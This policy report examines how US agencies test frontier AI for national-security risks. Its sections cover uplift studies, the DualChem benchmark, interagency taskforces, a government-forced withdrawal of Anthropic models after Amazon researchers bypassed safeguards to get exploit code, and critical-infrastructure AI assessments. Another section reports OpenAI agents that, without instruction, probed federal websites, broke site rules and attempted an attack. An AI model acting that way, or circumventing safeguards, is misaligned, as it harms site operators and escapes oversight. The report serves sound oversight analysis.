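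The last principle is hard to follow for dangerous subjects. Other scientists need the exact tasks to repeat a study, but publishing them could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the answers. A nuclear uplift study would be even harder, because the graders, and perhaps the volunteers, would need security clearances.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators start with a particular attacker and the tools that person already has. They should then ask which obstacle the model removes and how much it changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required expertise. This helps evaluators choose volunteers, a common problem because novices tend to show the largest gains, but an expert who needs help with one last step may be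 the greater danger.

#### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's draft of November 24, Special Publication 2400-801, sets out practices for evaluating uplift. NIST will accept comments until February 22, 2027, so there is no final federal guidance on uplift studies yet, and the final version will be voluntary.

Common practices would still be valuable. If one company gives its control group a search engine and a library while another gives its control group nothing, the second will probably report more uplift even if the two models are equally helpful. An agency that receives both reports could wrongly conclude that the second company's model is more dangerous.

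#### What a biology study found

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked on the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. The novices with models consistently did better than the internet group and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

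This is strong evidence that models can replace some expert knowledge in computer-based tasks. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the participants worked only on computers ("in silico") and never had to grow, purify or handle anything, which people can repeatedly fail to do even when they know the right procedure.

The tests also go out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, the statistical method CAISI uses to compare models, and found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, since a task can't show which model is better once every leading model solves it. Recent progress was mostly on difficult tasks that researchers expect to be relevant to real risks. High scores on old questions are therefore a poor reason for alarm, but gains on the remaining hard ones deserve attention.

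### The DualChem benchmark

CAISSI's most visible recent contribution in chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale released on October 28, 2026. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and CAISSI announced in February 2025. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the benchmark's scope and question types.

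The DualChem benchmark contains 600 questions on areas such as designing molecules, making and purifying substances, and managing information. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Most older safety tests use openly malicious requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same answer could help a student rescue an experiment or help someone make something harmful.

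Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports results for more than 30 models and for people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry.

| Who answered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chemistry graduates without a model | 32% |
| Chemistry graduates with a model | 48% |
| Average model alone | 50% |
| Best models alone | 67% |

With a model's help, the graduates raised their score by about 16 percentage points, an increase of about half. They then did about as well as the average model did alone, so they may mostly have passed on the model's answers. If so, their degrees added little, and people with less training might have scored nearly as well.

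These participants were not novices in the usual sense, although Sehwag spoke to FedScoop about the uplift a novice could get. In its announcement, Scale also didn't report how many people took part or whether the unassisted group could search the web. If it couldn't, some of the 16 points would come from having any way to look things up. The result is good evidence that models help people answer such questions, but it doesn't show how much closer anyone would come to making a weapon.

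The models often identified a question as potentially harmful but answered it anyway. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have ordinary reasons, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. It is more troubling that the models' refusals had little to do with the balance of risk and benefit. Their ratings of how serious a risk was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Making a model refuse more often wouldn't fix this by itself, because the model would refuse many questions it should answer.

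Scale has kept DualChem's questions private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the test useful to CAISI for evaluating future models, but outsiders must largely trust Scale's account of how hard and fair it is. Scale also has a commercial interest in the project's success, and the same executive said the company could build similar tests in any field the government wanted.

### Which dangers have a lead agency?

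In practice, the Energy Department clearly leads the evaluation of nuclear dangers, mainly because no other agency has the knowledge to replace it. CAISI leads the evaluation of chemical and biological dangers, but only in unclassified work.

| Danger | Unclassified testing | Classified testing | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, by expertise | Energy Department, by expertise | Red-teaming of Claude and the classifier |
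| Chemical | CAISSI | No clear lead | DualChem |
| Biological | CAISSI | No clear lead | None that identifies each agency's part |
| Cyber | CAISSI | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | CAISSI's assessments of Chinese models |

Executive Order 14409 strengthened only the work described in the last row. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, even if it could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer could still submit it to CAISSI under a voluntary agreement.

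The scheme could reasonably leave out the other dangers. Early access to a good hacking model gives companies time to repair their software. A hospital with a few weeks' early access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge could do much less, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. The most useful response is probably to improve the model's safeguards, which is the developer's job.

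But this is a reason not to copy the cyber scheme's early access for trusted partners. It is a much weaker reason not to assign classified testing to an agency. If CAISI's tests suggested that a new model could help with a biological weapon, the centre could ask cleared experts at the Energy Department or Homeland Security for a second opinion. No public document names an agency that would have to give one, or sets how much added help from a model would be too much.

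## How do the agencies work together, and what happened when they had to?

The agencies cooperate through a taskforce chaired by NIST's AI evaluation centre, agreements between individual departments and, since October 2026, a White House group under the director of national intelligence. Most of this cooperation is voluntary. In June 2026, when officials decided that a commercial model was too dangerous to leave on the market, they conferred mainly by phone, and the Commerce Department acted on its own authority. In two later incidents, it was unclear which agency was in charge.

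### The TRAINS taskforce

The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on November 20, 2024, four weeks after Biden's memorandum divided model testing among the agencies. NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out that memorandum. The centre has chaired it from the start. The other founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the office that promotes AI in the armed forces
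- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

The agencies planned to write tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises together. Their subjects included critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, which NIST did not name. A NIST presentation that March had listed only the centre and the other founding members. Either several agencies joined that spring or NIST counted them differently in the two documents. For example, the March list comes to seven bodies if the NSA and CISA are counted separately from their parent departments.

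It matters who joined later because the Treasury, which has a leading role in the early-access scheme for new models, was not a founding member. If it has not joined, two different groups of officials may be discussing the same models.

It is hard to tell what the taskforce has produced. One of its stated goals is to pass findings to the national security agencies that can use them, so much of its output would never become public. There are some signs of cooperation. The centre built some of the benchmarks in its DeepSeek evaluation with other agencies, and its newer agreements let experts from other agencies join tests through the taskforce. But NIST's announcement and its March presentation describe no particular benchmark, risk assessment or exercise as the taskforce's own work. The centre itself had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST has not said how many involved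 other taskforce members.

The taskforce also lost its original basis when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026. It can continue under the AI Action Plan, which recommends that the centre work with expert agencies, but its chair has no publicly known authority to make members lend staff or share results. That month's executive order created a competing arrangement because it did not give the centre the central role in model testing, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out.

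### The agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments

The Commerce and Energy Departments also signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024 to research advanced models and test their risks to public safety, including risks to energy supplies and other critical infrastructure. The Energy Department contributes its laboratories' scientists and technical capacity, and Commerce contributes NIST's AI centre, which has methods for testing commercial models and contacts with developers.

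The departments also planned to explore classified tests for chemical and biological dangers, and to work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let one party analyse another's data without seeing all of it. These would help when a developer and a laboratory both have information they want to keep secret.

The exchange makes sense because the laboratories have supercomputers and scientists with security clearances, while the centre has regular access to unreleased models. But a memorandum of understanding usually doesn't commit either side to spend money or meet deadlines. The Energy Department can also test models without the agreement. Its nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024 under a direct partnership with the company. Little is publicly known about what the two departments have done under their agreement.

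### Sharing tests, staff and secrets

Benchmarks are the easiest thing to share. NIST's AI centre has research agreements that allow it to share its improved versions of partners' private benchmarks. NIST says its partners include Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and a consortium of more than 290 organisations.

Two agencies can still get very different results from the same benchmark. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a simulated network attack on each attempt. An agency that allows one attempt will record a success 10% of the time. If another agency allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the figure is

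1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. The agencies therefore have to agree on the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools, as well as on the questions. Wider sharing also makes it more likely that the questions will leak into a model's training data. The NSA has the opposite problem with its classified benchmarks, which it cannot show to NIST employees without clearances.

Lending staff helps agencies share knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how a skilled tester decides that a model failed because of a faulty tool rather than a lack of ability. But the lending agency loses a scarce specialist, and the borrowing agency normally has to reimburse the cost, which is a burden for a centre as small as NIST's. The June order tried to increase the supply of specialists. According to the Congressional Research Service, it gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human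 resources agency, until August 1 to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through a programme called the US Tech Force.

New employees can't start on classified tests until they have a security clearance, and the background check may take months. A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, and they must also need the particular information for their job. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear secrets, so an analyst with a top-secret clearance from the Defense Department can't automatically read about weapon design. Clearances are generally limited to American citizens, which excludes many of the researchers who understand AI models best.

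Classified testing also requires a computer that can run the model and hold the secret questions. Government facilities may not have enough of the specialised chips that the largest models need. A developer may be reluctant to install its model there, because anyone who copies the weights has taken its main product. After the test, the developer's engineers may not be allowed to see the answers they are supposed to correct. Energy Department staff avoided part of this problem in their work with Anthropic by writing a list of warning signs that the company's employees could read.

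In June 2026 Anthropic promised to provide computing capacity for government tests and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This would save the agencies money and time, but make them depend on equipment and advice from the company whose model they are judging. It would not help with the most secret tests unless the computers and staff met the government's security requirements.

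Confidential company data is perhaps the most delicate thing to share. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. NIST's AI centre promises to share its results with developers in confidence, but the taskforce also aims to distribute findings within the government. How a tester can do both depends on the terms of each agreement, which the public mostly can't read. The centre could probably warn the NSA that a model is unusually good at hacking without describing how the company built it. But to check the finding, the NSA might need the details that the company wants to protect.

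A developer also has reason to care which agency receives its data. The Defense Department, for example, was in court against Anthropic while other agencies were testing the company's models. Agreements would work better if they specified in advance which agencies could see test results and whether a regulator could use them against the developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to an Associated Press article in Fortune, the group's task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

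The task force's members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition agency), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Ruberry describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders, while the Associated Press names only Clayton as leader.

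The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government is responsible for. If that period began with the announcement, it ends on February 1, 2027. The group has no publicly known legal powers of its own, such as the power to fine a developer or block a release, but some of its members run agencies that can investigate companies or direct military testing. Its influence comes mainly from its members' rank and its direct access to the president.

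The announcement did not change Executive Order 14409, which requires agencies to consult two older White House offices, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton took over the White House's AI portfolio, including broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He therefore seems to outrank the older offices on AI in general, while they keep their specific duties under the order. No public document specifies whose view would prevail if Clayton and the national cyber director disagreed about a model.

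The published lists of members, which may be incomplete, do not include the national cyber director, the science adviser or the commerce secretary. The commerce secretary's absence would be the most serious gap, because the Commerce Department includes NIST's AI centre and the office that controls exports, both of which were central to the dispute with Anthropic in June.

Clayton has access to the intelligence agencies' secrets and information about foreign AI, which helps him judge threats. He is a less obvious choice for settling questions about hospitals, banks or consumers, because he has no regulatory authority in those areas. He also does not run the NSA day to day, because it is part of the Defense Department.

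### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for vetted organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. Three days later the government made Anthropic withdraw both versions from foreign users, and the company shut them off for everyone.

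According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had notified the government of the upcoming release several times and the government had not objected. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the release.

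Part of the reason was a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off one global telecommunications company when the government asked.

One agency wanted controls, but Anthropic had heard no objection. No one in the government appears to have been responsible for giving Anthropic a single answer before the release.

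The following table uses Eastern time.

| Date | What happened | Who acted for the government |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards; they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | White House and Treasury |
| June 12, morning | Officials met and urged Anthropic to withdraw the models | White House, with several departments |
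| June 12, about 1 p.m. | A caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take them down | Commerce, according to Herrera and Nolan |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the formal order | Commerce |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic had taken both models offline | None |
| June 26 | About 100 organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again | Commerce |
| June 30 | The remaining controls ended | Commerce |

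#### Who was told and who decided

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took its warning to the Treasury, not to an agency that tests models. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. At least five other companies called senior officials. After that, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director at the time, convened the White House meeting, according to The Decoder.

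Bessent, Cairncross, Wiles and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were among those who spoke to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei in three calls that day, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the models.

Only the Commerce Department had an obvious legal tool. Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models, even a foreign employee of Anthropic inside the United States. American export rules treat such access as an export to the person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting the models off altogether.

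The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activity that may support weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used these letters for exports of computer chips to China. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that applying this authority to a publicly available AI service was on "very shaky legal ground".

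Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the process before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told members there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

This let the government act quickly. A full review by four departments could hardly have finished in an afternoon, and if Fable 5 really had given the public dangerous capabilities, each day would have mattered. But a quick call to the agencies already using the models would have been worthwhile. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA was using the latest version of Mythos and that the order affected its access too. The order also interrupted organisations' use of Mythos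 to repair their software.

#### Who assessed the danger

Officials have pointed to two agencies as the source of their technical evidence. The AI Daily Brief reported that on the June 12 calls, Cairncross and Bessent cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the risk, he replied that assessment was the job of NIST's AI centre, in another part of the department. He also said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

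Both agencies may have contributed, but neither has published an assessment from before the order. The only detailed account of the centre's part comes from Anthropic and describes later work. The company reported that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce acted against its own testers' judgement if they already held that view of the old safeguards on June 12, but it may have acted without a finished evaluation from them if they reached that view only afterwards.

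Public evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery was narrower than officials believed. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploitation task to eight other models, including some of its own weaker models and models from OpenAI and a Chinese developer, and all eight succeeded. If that comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no help beyond what other models already offered.

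Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and she saw the evidence through the company, but the government has published nothing that contradicts the comparison. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, in which the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have moved to fix the problem or pause access.

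#### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. On June 26, the Commerce Department granted the first relief by clearing Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce cleared the version with fewer safeguards first because it could control who received it.

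To regain permission for Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, tests of their safeguards as well as their capabilities, and faster warnings about serious bypasses. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale would have helped on June 12, when officials and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how useful the bypass was to an attacker.

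#### Effects on voluntary testing

The suspension came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, before the agencies' deadline to finish designing its early-access scheme. The scheme does not require licenses, but the export controls showed developers that Commerce could require them by other means. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the order.

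The threat may lead developers to submit more models for testing. OpenAI limited the first release of three of its GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials, although it said government reviews should not become the long-term default. But the case also makes CAISI's position harder. Developers lend it models partly because it is not a regulator, but just after the department shut a product down, Kessler named CAISI as the place where the department assesses risk. A cautious company might now ask whether results it shares with CAISI could reach the export control office.

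The public still doesn't know which official made the final decision, what the NSA concluded, or whether CAISI advised Lutnick before he signed the letter. The department also hasn't published the standard Anthropic had to meet to have the controls lifted, so other developers can't tell what they would have to do.

### OpenAI's agents on federal websites

OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026 that its agents had used several federal websites in unexpected ways. They had visited two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and accessed data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. The company found no sign that the agents had used SEC login details, reached private information or changed any data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was still reviewing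 how its agents had used the internet during training and testing.

Both agencies said the AI agents had exposed no private data (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). The incident was much less serious than the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that two of its models were responsible for that attack.

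Outside researchers found activity on a wider range of government sites. Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI behaviour, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple attack on the Education Department's civil rights data site. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) lists activity on sites belonging to the White House, the Defense, Justice and Commerce Departments, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the SEC and five states. Some agents broke the sites' published rules. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information, and Transluce could not clearly trace all the activity to OpenAI.

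#### No agency spoke for the government

OpenAI said it was notifying each organisation whose systems its agents might have affected. The SEC, Commerce and Education each responded about their own websites, but the public accounts do not identify an agency that collected the reports and investigated them together.

CISA was the natural candidate because it defends civilian government networks, and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to report security incidents to it. It is less clear whether these visits counted as incidents. Reading a public web page is not normally an incident, and OpenAI stressed that its notices did not necessarily mean a security incident had occurred. But the statute's definition also covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. The failed attack on the Education Department's site probably meets that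 definition. For an agent that only ignored a website's terms of use, the answer depends on whether those terms count as an acceptable use policy.

A central recipient would have helped, even though the damage was slight. To a single agency, a few odd requests from an automated visitor look like ordinary internet traffic. Someone can see the pattern only by comparing many agencies' records, and in this case outsiders did that using public archives of web activity. Transluce then showed OpenAI some of the data. In their published statements, none of the agencies says it noticed the agents before the company or the researchers did.

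#### Who should examine the models

Besides protecting the websites, someone has to find out why the agents behaved as they did and whether a later model will behave worse. CAISI's presidential assignment to test for models acting harmfully on their own ended when Biden's 2024 memorandum did.

The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 measure how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to hack without instructions. A model that is mediocre at hacking but often ignores rules could stay below the NSA's threshold and still bother hundreds of government websites, while a very capable model could exceed the threshold and never misbehave. CAISI has an agreement with OpenAI and could test for this tendency, but no agency publicly took on the task after the disclosure.

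The public also does not know when OpenAI told each agency, whether CISA received a report, or whether any agency asked the company to stop training agents on the open internet. The case therefore mainly shows how little happens publicly when a problem falls under several agencies and is too small to be an emergency. It shows less about how well the agencies can cooperate.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

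On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

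The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

On December 2, before the announcement, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use and posed no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break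 RSA-2048* (2026).

#### Which agencies would have to respond

Several agencies share responsibility for cryptography. NIST sets the standards for civilian agencies, which companies around the world also adopt. The NSA decides which cryptography national security systems must use. CISA helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators protect their networks, including by replacing old encryption.

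The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws is a poor fit for dealing with weak algorithms. The maker of a flawed program can issue a patch, but a weak algorithm may be built into browsers, payment systems and industrial equipment from thousands of makers, who all have to replace it. Some of that equipment may stay in service for decades and be difficult to update.

NIST would normally invite cryptographers everywhere to examine a weakness before changing a standard. That isn't possible while the methods are secret, but publishing them now could help attackers exploit them before anyone has replaced the algorithms. As a reasonable compromise, the companies could show the work to mathematicians at NIST and the NSA, who could then tell operators what to replace first without explaining the attack. It is not publicly clear whether NIST's cryptographers have seen the work.

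The NSA's two roles conflict here, as they do with software flaws, because a weakness that endangers American networks might also help the agency read foreign messages. Its December 2 warning suggests that it gave priority to defending the most sensitive American systems. Banks, hospitals and utilities have less information. They know that a widely used algorithm is weaker than experts had believed, but not whether their own systems depend on it. They also can't safely wait for an attack before responding, because a thief can copy encrypted records today and decrypt them later.

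Early notice gave the government a chance to prepare that it did not have with Amazon's warning in June. The public doesn't know which agency the companies approached, how long that agency had the information before December 2, whether one office is now directing the response, or whether the NSA has tested the unreleased models themselves. Models that can find new weaknesses in widely used encryption seem likely to be labelled covered frontier models. Developers who decide to release them will have to find out whether the early-access scheme is enough or whether the Commerce Department will again require a licence.

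## How is the evaluation of AI in critical infrastructure organised?

Each sector risk management agency assesses the risks in its own sector, and CISA coordinates the agencies and looks for risks that cross sectors. Congress requires this general work by law, but the duty to report on AI every year came from Biden's Executive Order 14110 and ended with it. Outside auditors are known to have examined only one round of AI assessments, from January 2024. None of the 17 assessments in that round measured both how likely the risks were and how much harm they could do.

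### What the law requires

The section of the U.S. Code on sector risk management agencies gives each agency six responsibilities. The most important one for AI is to assess sector risk, which means identifying, judging and ranking risks. The agencies must also help operators reduce risks, act as the government's everyday contact for the sector, pass on information about threats, support the response to incidents, and help prepare for emergencies. They can recommend security measures, but this section gives them no power to impose any.

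The section does not mention AI. It requires agencies to consider "physical security and cybersecurity threats", so an agency could hardly ignore a widely used AI tool, which attackers can exploit like other software. But some AI failures fall into neither category. For example, a load-balancing program that misjudges a heat wave can cause a blackout without any attacker. An agency could leave such failures out of its assessment and still claim to have followed the law.

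Presidents set the details by directive. Biden's April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure, National Security Memorandum 22, made CISA the national coordinator. The Congressional Research Service explains that a new office in CISA was to be the single point of coordination for the sector agencies. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* lists the agency's duties, which include assessing risks within and across sectors, measuring progress, and identifying "systemically important entities", whose failure could cause damage across the country.

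Cross-sector work is especially useful for AI because many industries buy the same few models. Suppose banks use a model to check for fraud, hospitals use it to schedule staff, and both access it through the same cloud company. If that company's service failed, the Treasury would see a banking problem and HHS a hospital problem. An agency that looks at both sectors is more likely to notice the shared dependence before a failure.

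The 2024 memorandum also called for a national risk management plan every two years, based partly on the agencies' sector assessments. In *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, described this as part of a new risk management cycle. The first plan was due by the end of April 2025.

### The memorandum on hold

About six weeks before that deadline, Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which called for states and localities to take more responsibility for preparedness. DHS told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it paused work under the 2024 memorandum after the order, while officials reviewed federal policy. GAO added this account to the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DHS expected final guidance in June 2026 but said agencies would need more time after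 that to plan and carry it out.

The review was still going on in August 2026, according to a later GAO report described in Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026). The memorandum's disappearance from the White House website, which the blog emphasises, is weak evidence of a change in policy, since a new administration normally replaces the whole site and the old one is archived. The long pause matters more. Trump has neither publicly rescinded the memorandum nor issued a replacement, so CISA is still formally the national coordinator, under instructions that DHS is not fully carrying out.

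DHS has made more progress on replacing the confidential meetings with industry that it ended in March 2025. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA call meetings about an emerging threat at short notice, according to a former DHS official in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). CISA was still setting up ANCHOR-CI in September, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

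Confidential meetings matter for evaluating AI because operators have most of the evidence. A utility may be reluctant to admit that its AI tool nearly caused an accident if a competitor or journalist could obtain the record.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the March 2025 directives also instructed federal bodies to hand most of their work on infrastructure risk to the states. States know their local operators well, which should help when a small water company is deciding whether to trust an AI tool. But some states had declined to help with a federal list of vital assets, several saying they lacked the expertise to model complex infrastructure. Assessing AI would require even more expertise. It would also make little sense for forty states to evaluate the same commercial product separately.

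### Three kinds of AI risk

In December 2023, CISA's National Risk Management Center gave the sector agencies a common set of categories for their first AI assessments:

- Attacks using AI. An attacker uses AI to plan, automate or improve a physical or cyber attack, for example by writing convincing emails that trick a dam's staff into giving away their passwords.
- Attacks on AI. An attacker manipulates an AI system that infrastructure relies on, for example by feeding false meter readings to a program that balances the grid.
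- Failures in AI design or use. The system malfunctions or behaves in unintended ways because someone planned, built or ran it badly.

Each category of risk requires different evidence. Model tests by CAISI and the NSA mainly help assess attacks that use AI. To assess attacks on AI, an evaluator also needs to know who can access the system and its data. Assessing design failures also requires knowing how the operator runs the system.

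A single event can fall into more than one category. An intruder might use one AI system to work out which false readings would best deceive a second, and the operator's staff might not notice because they trusted the second system too much. An agency that assigns this event to only one category could miss the cheapest remedy, which may be to train the staff.

### The assessments of January 2024

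Executive Order 14110 gave the sector agencies 90 days, until January 29, 2024, to send DHS their first assessments, and required new ones every year. CISA held a workshop for the agencies on November 6, 2023, but did not issue the risk categories until December, which left the agencies at most about eight weeks to apply them.

All nine agencies met the deadline. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure, which is part of the government services and facilities sector. Of the 18 private-sector councils that answered GAO's questions, 17 said their agency had asked for their views on AI risks.

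The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS grouped into ten categories such as forecasting, detecting unusual events and guarding buildings. Operators mostly used AI for tasks they had already partly automated, and the agencies expected more complex uses later. The agencies also expected attackers to use AI to expand and improve their existing methods.

This was a useful survey of how operators used AI at the start of 2024, but it predates models such as Kimi K3 by more than two years, so it is of little use for understanding attackers' tools today. Estimates of attacks using AI probably go out of date fastest, because an attacker can switch to a better model in a day, while a utility may keep its control software for decades.

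### What the auditors found

GAO examined all 17 assessments between February and December 2024. It drew six criteria from federal guidance, including NIST's guide to risk assessments and its AI Risk Management Framework. It checked the criteria with experts inside and outside GAO, including DHS officials.

| What an assessment should do | Fully done | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document its method | 15 | 2 partly |
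| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk, from likelihood and impact together | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those remedies to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies described AI well and listed sensible precautions, but did poorly at connecting the two. One assessment discussed the risks of using AI to configure and run networks, and mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but named none of them. Another listed remedies for attacks using AI without linking them to the attacks it had described.

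Only one assessment estimated how likely its risks were. It must have left out at least one of threats, weaknesses and impact, because no assessment fully met the third criterion. GAO did not name the sectors because the information might be sensitive, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the electricity assessment was better than the one for dams.

The agencies blamed the shortcomings in their assessments on the short deadline, the speed at which AI was changing, and the lack of data on how operators used it. DHS's own template, which most agencies said they had followed, was probably a bigger cause than the deadline. It left out estimating likelihood, evaluating the level of risk and matching remedies to risks, the three steps where nearly every assessment fell short.

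The audit is therefore better evidence about DHS's instructions than about the agencies' skill. It also provides little evidence about whether the assessments were correct, because the auditors checked whether each one contained certain elements. An agency could have met all six criteria with poor estimates.

### Why likelihood and harm both matter

A list of risks does not help an agency decide what to do first. Take an invented water company with two AI problems. Criminals may use AI to write emails that trick its staff, and the AI tool that controls its chemical dosing may fail. Suppose the emails have a 50% chance of succeeding in a given year and would cost $200,000, while the dosing failure has a 1% chance and would cost $50 million. The average yearly loss from each is

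loss = likelihood × harm

which gives

emails: 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000

dosing failure: 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

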